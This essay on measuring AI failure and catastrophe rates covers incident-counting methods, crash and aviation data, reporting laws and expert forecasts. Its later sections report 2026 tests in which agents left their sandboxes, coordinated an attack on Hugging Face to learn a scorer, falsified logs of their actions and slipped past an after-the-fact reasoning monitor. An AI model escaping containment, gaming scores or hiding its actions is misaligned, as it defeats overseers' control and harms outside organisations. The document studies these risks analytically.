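Researchers can't estimate the odds ratio between two lists from the lists alone, so they have to defend a range for it using what they know about how people compiled them. If they can defend a range of 1 to 3, the total lies between 500 and 920, before allowing for chance. *The Central Role of the Identifying Assumption in Population Size Estimation (2021)* found that slight dependence between lists hardly changed an estimate of casualties, while stronger dependence produced estimates that differed more but stayed within a factor of ten of one another.

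The odds ratio in the newspaper example is 15, so a range of 1 to 3 would be far too narrow for databases that draw on the same newspapers. A better pair of lists would come from sources that detect failures in different ways, such as customer complaints and a random check of a company's logs.

Even with a correct count of incidents, the total harm would still be unknown, because the unrecorded incidents may be milder or more severe than the recorded ones. *Probabilistic Estimation of Hidden Migrant Fatalities Along the Central Mediterranean Route (2026)* therefore aims to estimate both how many fatal incidents went unrecorded and how many people died in them.

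### Comparing reports with other reports

Drug regulators often don't know how many people take a drug or what share of its side effects doctors report. They can still use *disproportionality analysis*, which compares the mix of reports about one drug with the mix about all the others. A shared collection of failure reports about AI agents might resemble these drug reports.

| | Deleted files | Other failures | Deleted files as a share |
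|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 60 | 940 | 6% |
| All other agents | 90 | 8,910 | 1% |

The proportional reporting ratio is 6% ÷ 1% = 6. In 2001, Stephen Evans and colleagues proposed that, for drugs, a ratio of at least 2 deserves attention if it is based on three or more reports and passes a statistical test for chance.

Agent A's amount of use doesn't affect the ratio, because twice as much use would double both of its columns. Its users' general readiness to complain doesn't affect the ratio either, because it changes both columns by the same factor. But the ratio can't show how often anything fails. If agent A were ten times as likely as the others to fail in every way, its mix of reports would look like theirs and the ratio would be 1.

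Publicity for one kind of failure doesn't cancel out in the ratio. After Summer Yue's post about OpenClaw, people who had lost email to the same agent had a particular reason to report it. OpenClaw's ratio for deletions could have risen sharply even if the software hadn't changed, so a high ratio is best treated as a reason to check the logs.

### Waymo's miles

The data on driverless cars is much better than the data on most AI systems. US regulators require companies to report certain crashes, and the cars record how far they drive. Waymo publishes its driverless mileage by city, and the total through June 2026 was 271 million miles. It calculates that its cars had 55 fewer crashes with serious or fatal injuries than average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same cities, a reduction of 95%.

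Those figures imply about three such crashes, compared with 58 expected from human drivers. Chance could produce three crashes if the expected number were anywhere from about 0.6 to 8.8, so the reduction is probably between 85% and 99% if the human benchmark is right. According to Waymo (2026), the comparison includes every crash, whoever was at fault.

Waymo carried out this analysis of its own cars. Its release notes (Waymo, 2025) show that the crashes come from mandatory federal reports, whose rules changed in June 2025. The company supplies the mileage and the human benchmark. The benchmark matters most for claims about crashes avoided, such as the company's figure of 841 fewer crashes with injuries, reported in *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles parcourus* (Loupia, 2026). That figure is the difference between a count of crashes and an estimate of how many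 human drivers would have had, so nobody can inspect the 841 crashes.

An independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety also found a large advantage for Waymo. It compared about 50 million driverless Waymo miles from 2021 to 2024 with 222 billion miles that people drove in the same places and years. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) gives the rates as 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers. The institute counted all crashes serious enough to report to the police, so its 68% figure is compatible with Waymo's 95% figure for the worst injuries. In Austin, one of the four cities, Waymo's crash rate was higher than human drivers', according to Benzinga's *Waymo Robotaxis Crashed 68% Less Than Human Drivers in Three Major Cities* (2026).

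Passengers could not have learned any of this from their own journeys. At 1.28 crashes per million miles, someone who rode 2,000 miles a year in Waymo's cars would expect one crash about every 390 years. At the human rate, they would expect one about every 120 years.

Even in this industry, the amount of use is partly guesswork. Mengesha and colleagues found that reported crashes of automated vehicles across all companies rose from 537 in 2024 to 1,021 in 2025. They estimate that mileage rose from 57 million to 187 million, so the rate fell from 9.4 to about 5.5 crashes per million miles. To get the 2025 mileage, they scaled up Waymo's total using the average of two estimates of its share of the industry, 49% and 68%. Using 49% gives a 2025 rate of about 4.4 and using 68% gives about 7.5, so the rate fell under either estimate.

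### Confidential reports in aviation

In December 1974 a TWA airliner crashed into a mountain while approaching Dulles airport near Washington. Six weeks earlier, a United crew had misunderstood the same approach and narrowly avoided the same mountain. United warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA's.

The near miss was one event with no denominator, and it would have been enough to prompt a correction. In 1976 the US government set up the Aviation Safety Reporting System to collect such cases. NASA runs it, so pilots and air traffic controllers send their reports to an agency that can't punish them. NASA removes names from the reports, and the aviation regulator generally waives penalties for unintentional violations if the pilot reports them within ten days.

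NASA warns against using the reports to estimate how common a problem is. If 50 pilots report a confusing runway sign, the sign may be unusually bad, the airport may be busy, or a pilots' union may have asked its members to write in. The reports show only that some pilots find the sign confusing, but that is enough reason for the airport to replace it.

Trout and colleagues recommend a similar voluntary, anonymised database for AI, run by the US standards agency NIST. Staff at AI companies could use it to report near misses that they can't discuss publicly, if the law protected them from their employers as well as from regulators.

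In *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025) find that public incident databases usually lack an agent's activity logs, documentation of the system and information about the tools it used. Without the logs, investigators may be unable to tell whether an agent misread its user's request or obeyed malicious text hidden in a web page. Ezell and colleagues want developers to keep this information and give it to investigators on request.

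### What the law requires companies to report

Three laws now require some AI companies to report incidents, though one does not take effect until 2027.

| Law | Who reports | What they report |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Companies behind high-risk systems, and developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" | Serious incidents |
| California's SB 53 | A handful of developers of the most advanced models | Catastrophic harm, security breaches and loss of control |
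| New York's RAISE Act (from 2027) | A similar handful | Similar events |

All these reports can stay confidential. EU reports go to national authorities or the EU's AI Office, and no one has a duty to combine them. Mengesha and colleagues add that the Act's definition of a serious incident leaves out many harms that most people would call serious. In November 2025 the European Commission also proposed postponing the rules for high-risk systems, which were originally due in August 2026.

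As of May 2026, Mengesha and colleagues knew of no other jurisdiction that required AI-specific incident reports or encouraged voluntary ones. The laws will help most with severe failures of the largest models, where authorities may hear of cases that newspapers miss. They will provide little information about failures like the builder's wrong refunds or an agent that deletes an inbox.

None of the three laws would give the public a failure rate. To calculate one, outsiders would also need to know how many tasks or conversations the reports came from, broken down by the situations in which a failure could occur, and how many failures a company's monitoring misses. The EU requires some companies to collect data on how their systems perform after release, but it doesn't specify how to analyse the data, so two companies' figures may not be comparable.

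### Two researchers with different counts

Suppose one researcher uses public posts to collect 300 cases of a coding agent deleting files without permission, and thinks the problem is widespread. Another runs the help desk at a firm that uses the same agent, has 12 cases, and thinks the problem is minor.

| | Public posts | Help desk |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded deletions | 300 | 12 |
| Tasks behind them | 60 million | 40,000 |
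| Recorded deletions per million tasks | 5 | 300 |
| Share of deletions reported | 1% | 60% |
| Estimated deletions per million tasks | 500 | 500 |

Correcting only for amount of use reverses the disagreement without resolving it, because the help desk's deletion rate now seems to be 60 times the rate outside the firm. Also correcting for the share of deletions reported shows that both samples fit a rate of one deletion in 2,000 tasks. But if the public had posted about 10% of deletions instead of 1%, the rate outside the firm would be one in 20,000, and the two researchers would have a real difference to explain.

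Neither researcher can therefore tell from their own records what share of deletions people report. Disproportionality analysis wouldn't supply that number, and capture-recapture would help only if the two groups had tasks in common. The developer could measure the deletion rate by checking a random sample of 20,000 tasks from outside the firm, whether or not anyone had complained about them. The sample should contain about ten deletions if the rate is one in 2,000 and about one if it is one in 20,000. Both researchers would have to agree beforehand on what counts as an unauthorised deletion, and someone other than the developer should draw the sample.

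Researchers would need less information to settle a dispute about whether deletions are becoming more common. Each could divide their own count by the amount of use, this year and next, and compare the two rates. The unknown share of deletions that get reported would cancel out as long as it stayed the same. The help desk could probably keep that share steady by asking staff the same question every month, but the researcher who relies on public posts could not, because one widely shared story might suddenly double it.

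Neither correction would help the tester and the builder, who know how much use their counts cover but count different failures. Finding temptations like the tester's in the builder's conversations would take a sample much larger than 20,000. If one conversation in 100,000 contains such a temptation, a sample of 300,000 would contain only about three.

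## Risks that have produced no incidents to count

With a large enough sample, the tester and the builder could learn how often agents break rules in secret, but the most worried researchers have in mind events such as AI systems seizing control of a country. That has never happened, so no sample could be used to measure how often it does, and correcting for use or under-reporting requires at least one event.

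### When an unknown probability decides the ranking

A frequent failure can matter less than one that has never occurred, because the size of a risk also depends on its severity:

expected harm per year = number of events expected in a year × harm from each

Suppose wrong answers from chatbots cost a million people $20 each, a total of $20 million a year. The other risk is a catastrophe that would cost $100 billion. Saeri and colleagues' panel counted financial losses above that amount as catastrophic.

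| Yearly chance of the catastrophe | Its expected harm per year | Larger risk |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | $1 billion | Catastrophe |
| 1 in 1,000 | $100 million | Catastrophe |
| 1 in 5,000 | $20 million | Equal |
| 1 in 100,000 | $1 million | Wrong answers |
| 1 in 10 million | $10,000 | Wrong answers |

In every row, the wrong answers happen a million times a year and the catastrophe has not happened yet, so we can't tell from experience which row is right. By the rule of three, ruling out a yearly chance of 1 in 5,000 with 95% confidence would take about 15,000 years without a catastrophe.

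Researchers are also unsure which row to believe. Someone might be 99% confident that the chance is 1 in 10 million, but give a 1% chance to a theory that puts it at 1 in 100. The average is then about 1 in 10,000, and nearly all of it comes from the theory this person thinks is wrong. The expected harm is $10 million, half the expected harm from wrong answers. If the person gave the theory a 3% chance, the expected harm would be $30 million and the ranking would reverse. Years of work on refund errors would not help anyone choose between 1% and 3%.

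*Beyond Pdoom for AI Risk*, from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, objects to expressing this much ignorance as a single probability. In its example, someone about to roll a die knows that at least one side has a star and at most four do. The chance of rolling a star is then at least 1/6 (the *belief*) and at most 4/6 (the *plausibility*). Applied to the table, this approach might give a range of $10,000 to $1 billion a year. The range reflects the uncertainty better than a single figure, but $20 million lies inside it, so a government would still need another way to decide which risk to put first.

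### Should catastrophic claims wait for failures?

Some researchers think claims about catastrophe should wait until somebody has observed the failures that would lead to it. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes sceptics with this view, who found theoretical arguments for AI risk unpersuasive but said that real demonstrations of dangerous abilities would change their minds. Their caution is reasonable, because people can imagine any number of disasters that have never happened, and a field that prepared for all of them would have no resources left for the harms it can already see.

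The sceptics also distrusted arguments with many steps. If a disaster requires five things to happen, each with an 80% chance given the ones before, its probability is only 0.8⁵, or 33%. But the same arithmetic can support the other side, because it doesn't determine whether disaster or safety is the outcome that needs five steps. According to a comment on the summary by Rosenberg and colleagues, the worried participants began their case by claiming that "non-extinction requires many things to go right". If safety requires five successes, each with the same 80% chance, the probability of disaster is 67%.

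The main objection to waiting for incidents is that past use is weak evidence about more capable systems. Most AI systems used so far lacked the abilities that a takeover would require. Someone who expects a takeover in 2029 and someone who expects none ever would both have predicted no takeover in 2024, so its absence that year has a likelihood ratio of 1 and should change neither person's mind. Waiting for the first case also makes no sense for extinction, since nobody would be left to report it. This second objection doesn't apply to a catastrophe that killed a million people, because survivors could report it.

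The absence of incidents is evidence against a threat model that predicted some by now. Suppose one theory implied a 90% chance that, by the end of 2026, laboratories would catch an agent hiding its actions, and a rival theory implied 30%. Catching one favours the first theory by 3 to 1, while catching none would have favoured the rival by 7 to 1 (0.7 ÷ 0.1). These ratios are credible only if people wrote down their predictions beforehand, because they can make almost any theory fit an incident afterwards.

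Both sides may call their position cautious. In 2001 Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI safety, used a toll bridge to show how the word is ambiguous. A cautious revenue forecaster assumes half the expected traffic, while a cautious engineer designs for ten times as much. A sceptic can therefore refuse to forecast a catastrophe and still support precautions against one.

### The anthropic shadow

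Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010) argue in *Anthropic Shadow* that people underestimate the chance of catastrophes that could have wiped them out, because only survivors can examine the historical record. They write mainly about natural risks such as asteroids and supervolcanoes. For example, people could never find the crater of a 100-kilometre asteroid that struck within the last million years, however common such asteroids were, because nobody would have survived to look for it.

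In their example, an enormous eruption has a 50% chance of happening in a given period, and humans have a 10% chance of surviving it. Imagine 1,000 planets like Earth. On 500 there is no eruption. On the other 500 there is one, and people survive on 50 of those. Survivors therefore live on 550 planets, and only 50 of these, or 1 in 11, have an eruption in their past. The true chance is 5.5 times higher. With P for the chance of an eruption and Q for the chance of surviving it, the general formula is:

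share of survivors with an eruption in their past = P × Q ÷ (1 − P + P × Q)

If a catastrophe would certainly kill everyone, no surviving observer will find one in their past, however probable it was. Ćirković and colleagues conclude that estimates based on the historical record deserve no confidence for such events. *SSA rejects anthropic shadow, too* criticises this argument and describes a version of it in which surviving the Cold War is no evidence that the danger of nuclear war was small.

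Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, replies that survival is evidence that the danger is small. The effect is easier to see over many periods. Suppose people have survived 11 periods and found signs of exactly one eruption. The table compares a true rate of 1 in 2 per period with the observed rate of 1 in 11.

| Evidence | If the rate is 1 in 2 | If the rate is 1 in 11 | Likelihood ratio |
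|---|---|---|---|
| People survive all 11 periods | 0.14% | 39% | 281 for the lower rate |
| Survivors find exactly one eruption | 39% | 9.9% | 3.9 for the higher rate |
| Both together | 0.05% | 3.9% | 72 for the lower rate |

The second row shows the anthropic shadow, in which a record of one eruption is more likely among survivors if eruptions are common. The first row is much stronger evidence in the other direction, so the two rows together favour the rate that people observed. The chance of surviving an eruption cancels out of the combined ratio because it multiplies both probabilities equally.

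The disagreement is partly about which kind of selection humanity's position resembles. A researcher who seeks out ten centenarians on a Mediterranean diet learns nothing about the diet from their long lives, but would learn a lot by picking ten young people on the diet at random and finding them all alive at 100. To decide which case is closer, Thomas imagines a Martian studying Earth's history. She could have found a dead planet, so she can treat Earth's survival as a sign that deadly eruptions are rare. Thomas argues that a human who knows the same facts should draw the same conclusion.

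The step from the Martian to the human depends on what people may infer from their own existence. Philosophers dispute this, and Thomas expects some readers to resist the step. *Against Anthropic Shadow* also argues that simply counting past catastrophes is probably fine, but it allows for a high chance of having missed something, since many smart people accept the argument it rejects. Judging by the eruption example, Thomas has the better case.

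Even if Thomas is right, that does not help AI sceptics much. The examples assume a constant rate, whereas AI systems gain new abilities every few months. The record is also very short. If the chance of an AI catastrophe had been 20% in each of the four years since ChatGPT's release, the chance of getting through all four would still have been 41%.

### When small accidents predict large ones

Nuclear engineers have also had to estimate the chance of accidents they have rarely or never seen. Since 1979 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has run a programme that studies *precursors*, faults that did little damage but could have led to something much worse. For each fault, analysts estimate the chance that it would have gone on to damage the reactor's core, given the safeguards still working. The fault counts as a precursor if that chance was at least one in a million.

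Take a pump that fails while two independent backups remain, one of which fails 1 time in 100 and the other 1 time in 50. The chance of core damage was 1/100 × 1/50, or 1 in 5,000. If ten such faults occur in 1,000 years of reactor operation, the estimated rate of core damage by this route is:

10 × (1 ÷ 5,000) ÷ 1,000 = 2 in a million per reactor per year

Engineers who counted only damaged cores would have had none, and could have said only that the rate was probably below 3 in 1,000.

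A single near miss can show in detail how a serious accident could happen. In September 1977, a relief valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse reactor in Ohio, and operators misread the situation and shut off the emergency cooling. The reactor was running at low power, and they recovered in time. Eighteen months later, a similar sequence melted part of the core at Three Mile Island, where the reactor was built by the same manufacturer.

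This method works because engineers know which sequence of failures leads to a meltdown and have tested the safeguards. Its estimates are misleading when one cause can defeat several safeguards at once. At Fukushima in 2011, a tsunami flooded backup generators and electrical equipment together. If a flood could knock out both backups in the example, the true risk would be far higher than 1 in 5,000.

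Safety managers have often relied on a much looser idea. In 1931 Herbert Heinrich, who worked for an American insurance company, proposed that for every accident with a major injury there were 29 with minor injuries and 300 with none. Many managers took *Heinrich's triangle* to mean that preventing small accidents would reduce deaths in proportion. Critics such as the safety engineer Fred Manuele point out that nobody can check Heinrich's original records and that severe accidents often have different causes from minor ones. Before an explosion killed 15 people at BP's Texas City refinery in 2005, managers had taken its improving record on personal injuries as a sign that the plant itself was safe.

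A count of small AI failures can mislead in the same way. The builder could eliminate 90% of the wrong refunds without making a takeover any less likely, because the two probably don't share a cause. The tester's hidden rule-breaking is more likely to be a precursor, since most accounts of a takeover involve an AI system that deceives its supervisors. But nobody knows the steps from deception to takeover as well as engineers know the steps that lead to a meltdown, and nobody has been able to test the safeguards against systems that don't exist yet.

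### What the 2026 break-ins foreshadow

During tests in 2026, agents built on OpenAI's and Anthropic's models left the environments they were meant to stay in and entered outside organisations' systems. Investigators largely agree on what the agents did but disagree about what kind of warning it was.

The mildest interpretation is that people set up the tests badly, which is roughly the view Anthropic took in July. Its agents had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the real internet. If that were the full explanation, the remedy would be better isolation.

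In September Anthropic (2026) withdrew that reading after a closer study of Claude Mythos 5. The model had written repeatedly that its surroundings were simulated. Researchers showed other copies of the model the same outputs without the earlier context, and those copies were much more likely to recognise that the system was real. Adding clearer evidence of this to the record did not meaningfully change what the model did, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic now blames biased reasoning and recklessness. It regards these as more severe forms of faults it had already seen, because each agent worked alone, kept to its assigned task and did not try to hide its actions.

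In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, written for METR, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) examined the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. About 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack. Some risked failing their own tasks by running experiments to gain information for the group. Agents also looked for ways to falsify the records of their actions, and succeeded on a small scale in roughly 7% of the transcripts the investigators evaluated.

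These events resemble a loss of control more than Anthropic's cases do because the agents coordinated and concealed their actions, though not because of their motive. Many of the agents had mistakenly received impossible tasks, and they seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked. The investigators spent six days at OpenAI and left much of the analysis to AI agents that they describe as often unreliable. They did not cover earlier incidents during training, so their account is better evidence of how the agents behaved than of why training produced such agents.

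*What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* (2026), from the think tank Institute for Security and Technology (IST), places the incidents at level 2 on a loss-of-control scale from 0 to 5. The agents had affected real systems, and several warning signs had appeared together. IST criticizes other analyses as either very alarmist or too dismissive. It published this assessment on 6 August, before the fuller investigations by METR and Anthropic. Unlike a nuclear engineer's estimate, a level on this scale gives no probability that the higher levels will follow.

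Anthropic's figures show why such a probability would be hard to supply. Its widest search covered about 481 million transcripts and found four incidents, or one in 120 million. In a simulated version of the Mythos 5 case, with no solution inside the permitted limits, that model took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and two newer models did so about 30% of the time. Most of the 481 million transcripts did not put the model in a comparable situation. As with the tester and the builder, the missing number is how often such situations arise in real use.

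Anthropic also checked which safeguards would have caught its three main incidents. New monitors that block actions as they happen reliably caught them. Monitors that review an agent's reasoning afterwards would have missed the Mythos 5 case, because the monitor also accepted the agent's claims about a simulation. The same bad reasoning would have defeated both the model's own restraint and the monitor, so multiplying their failure rates would understate the risk.

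The readings lead to different predictions. If poor isolation was the main cause, break-ins should almost stop once companies repair their test environments. If the models' dispositions matter more, agents should also find ways around restrictions in ordinary work when a task is hard enough. Evidence on the trend is mixed. The newer Claude models behaved better in the simulation, but IST notes that earlier OpenAI models had met the same obstacle in the test environment and given up. Their lack of skill or persistence had been an unintended safeguard, and it disappeared when the models improved.

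Neither Anthropic nor METR reports an agent that wanted power for its own sake. Someone with Christiano's threat model can still treat the attack as an early stage of the sequence, because it involved systems gaming their scores and working around the people in charge. A sceptic can call it reckless software that only cheated on a test. Evidence of how training produces such motives would do more to settle the disagreement than another break-in. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR wants companies to log these incidents systematically and to look for that evidence in the most serious ones.

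### Forecasts without a track record

Without past cases, forecasters have to rely on judgement, and Saeri and colleagues' panel disagreed most about risks of this kind. For dangerous capabilities, the panel's average estimate of the probability of a catastrophe within five years was 21.5%, with a 95% interval of 16.9% to 26.4%. The interval describes uncertainty in the average, but because between 34 and 163 experts rated each risk, its width implies that individual answers had a standard deviation of between 14 and 31 percentage points.

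The panel's numbers also look too high to take literally. Experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe by late 2030. If those 18 risks were independent, at 10% each, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 1 − 0.9¹⁸, or 85%. The risks overlap considerably, which would lower that figure. The survey format may also have raised the estimates. Experts divided 100 points among five levels of harm, so an expert who had no idea and spread the points evenly would give catastrophe a 20% chance. Saeri and colleagues describe the results as a summary of beliefs rather than real-world frequencies.

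Rosenberg and colleagues, at the Forecasting Research Institute, tested whether long discussion would bring such beliefs closer together. In April and May 2023 they recruited 11 people worried about AI and 11 sceptics. The worried participants were specialists referred by staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the project, and by others in the effective altruism movement. Nine of the sceptics were *superforecasters*, generalists with excellent records at predicting world events, and two were specialists. Over eight weeks, the median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median worried participant spent 31.

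| Median forecast | Worried group | Sceptics |
|---|---|---|
| AI causes an existential catastrophe by 2100, at the start | 25% | 0.10% |
| The same, at the end | 20% | 0.12% |
| AI better than people at over 95% of economically relevant mental work by 2100 | 88% | 90% |
| AI causes extinction or other severe harm to humanity within 1,000 years | 40% | 30% |
| Year in which AI replaces humans as the main force shaping the future | 2045 | 2450 |

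Many participants said that something other than the arguments they had heard changed their forecasts. Each group could summarise the other's case well, so misunderstanding is unlikely to explain their disagreement. The sceptics also expected very capable AI, but they thought the world would change slowly afterwards. The worried group compared humans to the large animals that died out on most continents after people arrived.

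The participants also looked for *cruxes*, the questions whose answers, due by 2030, would most change their minds. One of the best was whether METR or a similar group would find that AI systems could do things like copy themselves and avoid being shut down. Rosenberg and colleagues expected the answer to close only about 5% of the gap, or 1.2 of 22.7 percentage points.

Evidence can matter to both sides and still leave them far apart. In an invented example, a worried forecaster puts the risk at 20% and a sceptic puts it at 0.12%. The worried forecaster thinks METR is 80% likely to make a particular finding, and would move to 23% if METR made it and 8% if not. The sceptic thinks the finding is 10% likely, and would move to 0.66% or 0.06%. If METR made the finding, the sceptic's estimate would rise more than fivefold, but the gap between the two would grow from about 20 percentage points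 to 22. The gap would shrink to about 8 points only if METR did not make it, which the worried forecaster considers unlikely.

A small shift is not unusual for this kind of project. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, about 34% of the scholars asked said that working with an opponent had changed beliefs, 24% said it had not, and 41% said it was complicated. The AI project had only 22 participants, chosen because they disagreed, so it can't show how far researchers in general would move. The participants' social circles may also matter, because one of the most informative questions for both groups was whether their own peers would change their minds.

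Neither camp has a better track record so far. The Forecasting Research Institute has scored 38 short-term questions, all resolved by mid-2025, from an earlier and larger tournament. Superforecasters and specialists were about equally accurate, and both underestimated AI progress. That underestimate should make the sceptics less sure of their distant dates, but forecasting what AI can do is a different skill from forecasting whether it will kill people.

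The attack on Hugging Face nearly matched the demonstration the sceptics had asked for. It was real, independent investigators documented it, and the agents had worked together against their instructions. But METR's report does not describe agents copying themselves to new computers to avoid being shut down, which the sceptics had also required. Asking the same 22 people the original questions again would show how much weight each side gives to a near match.
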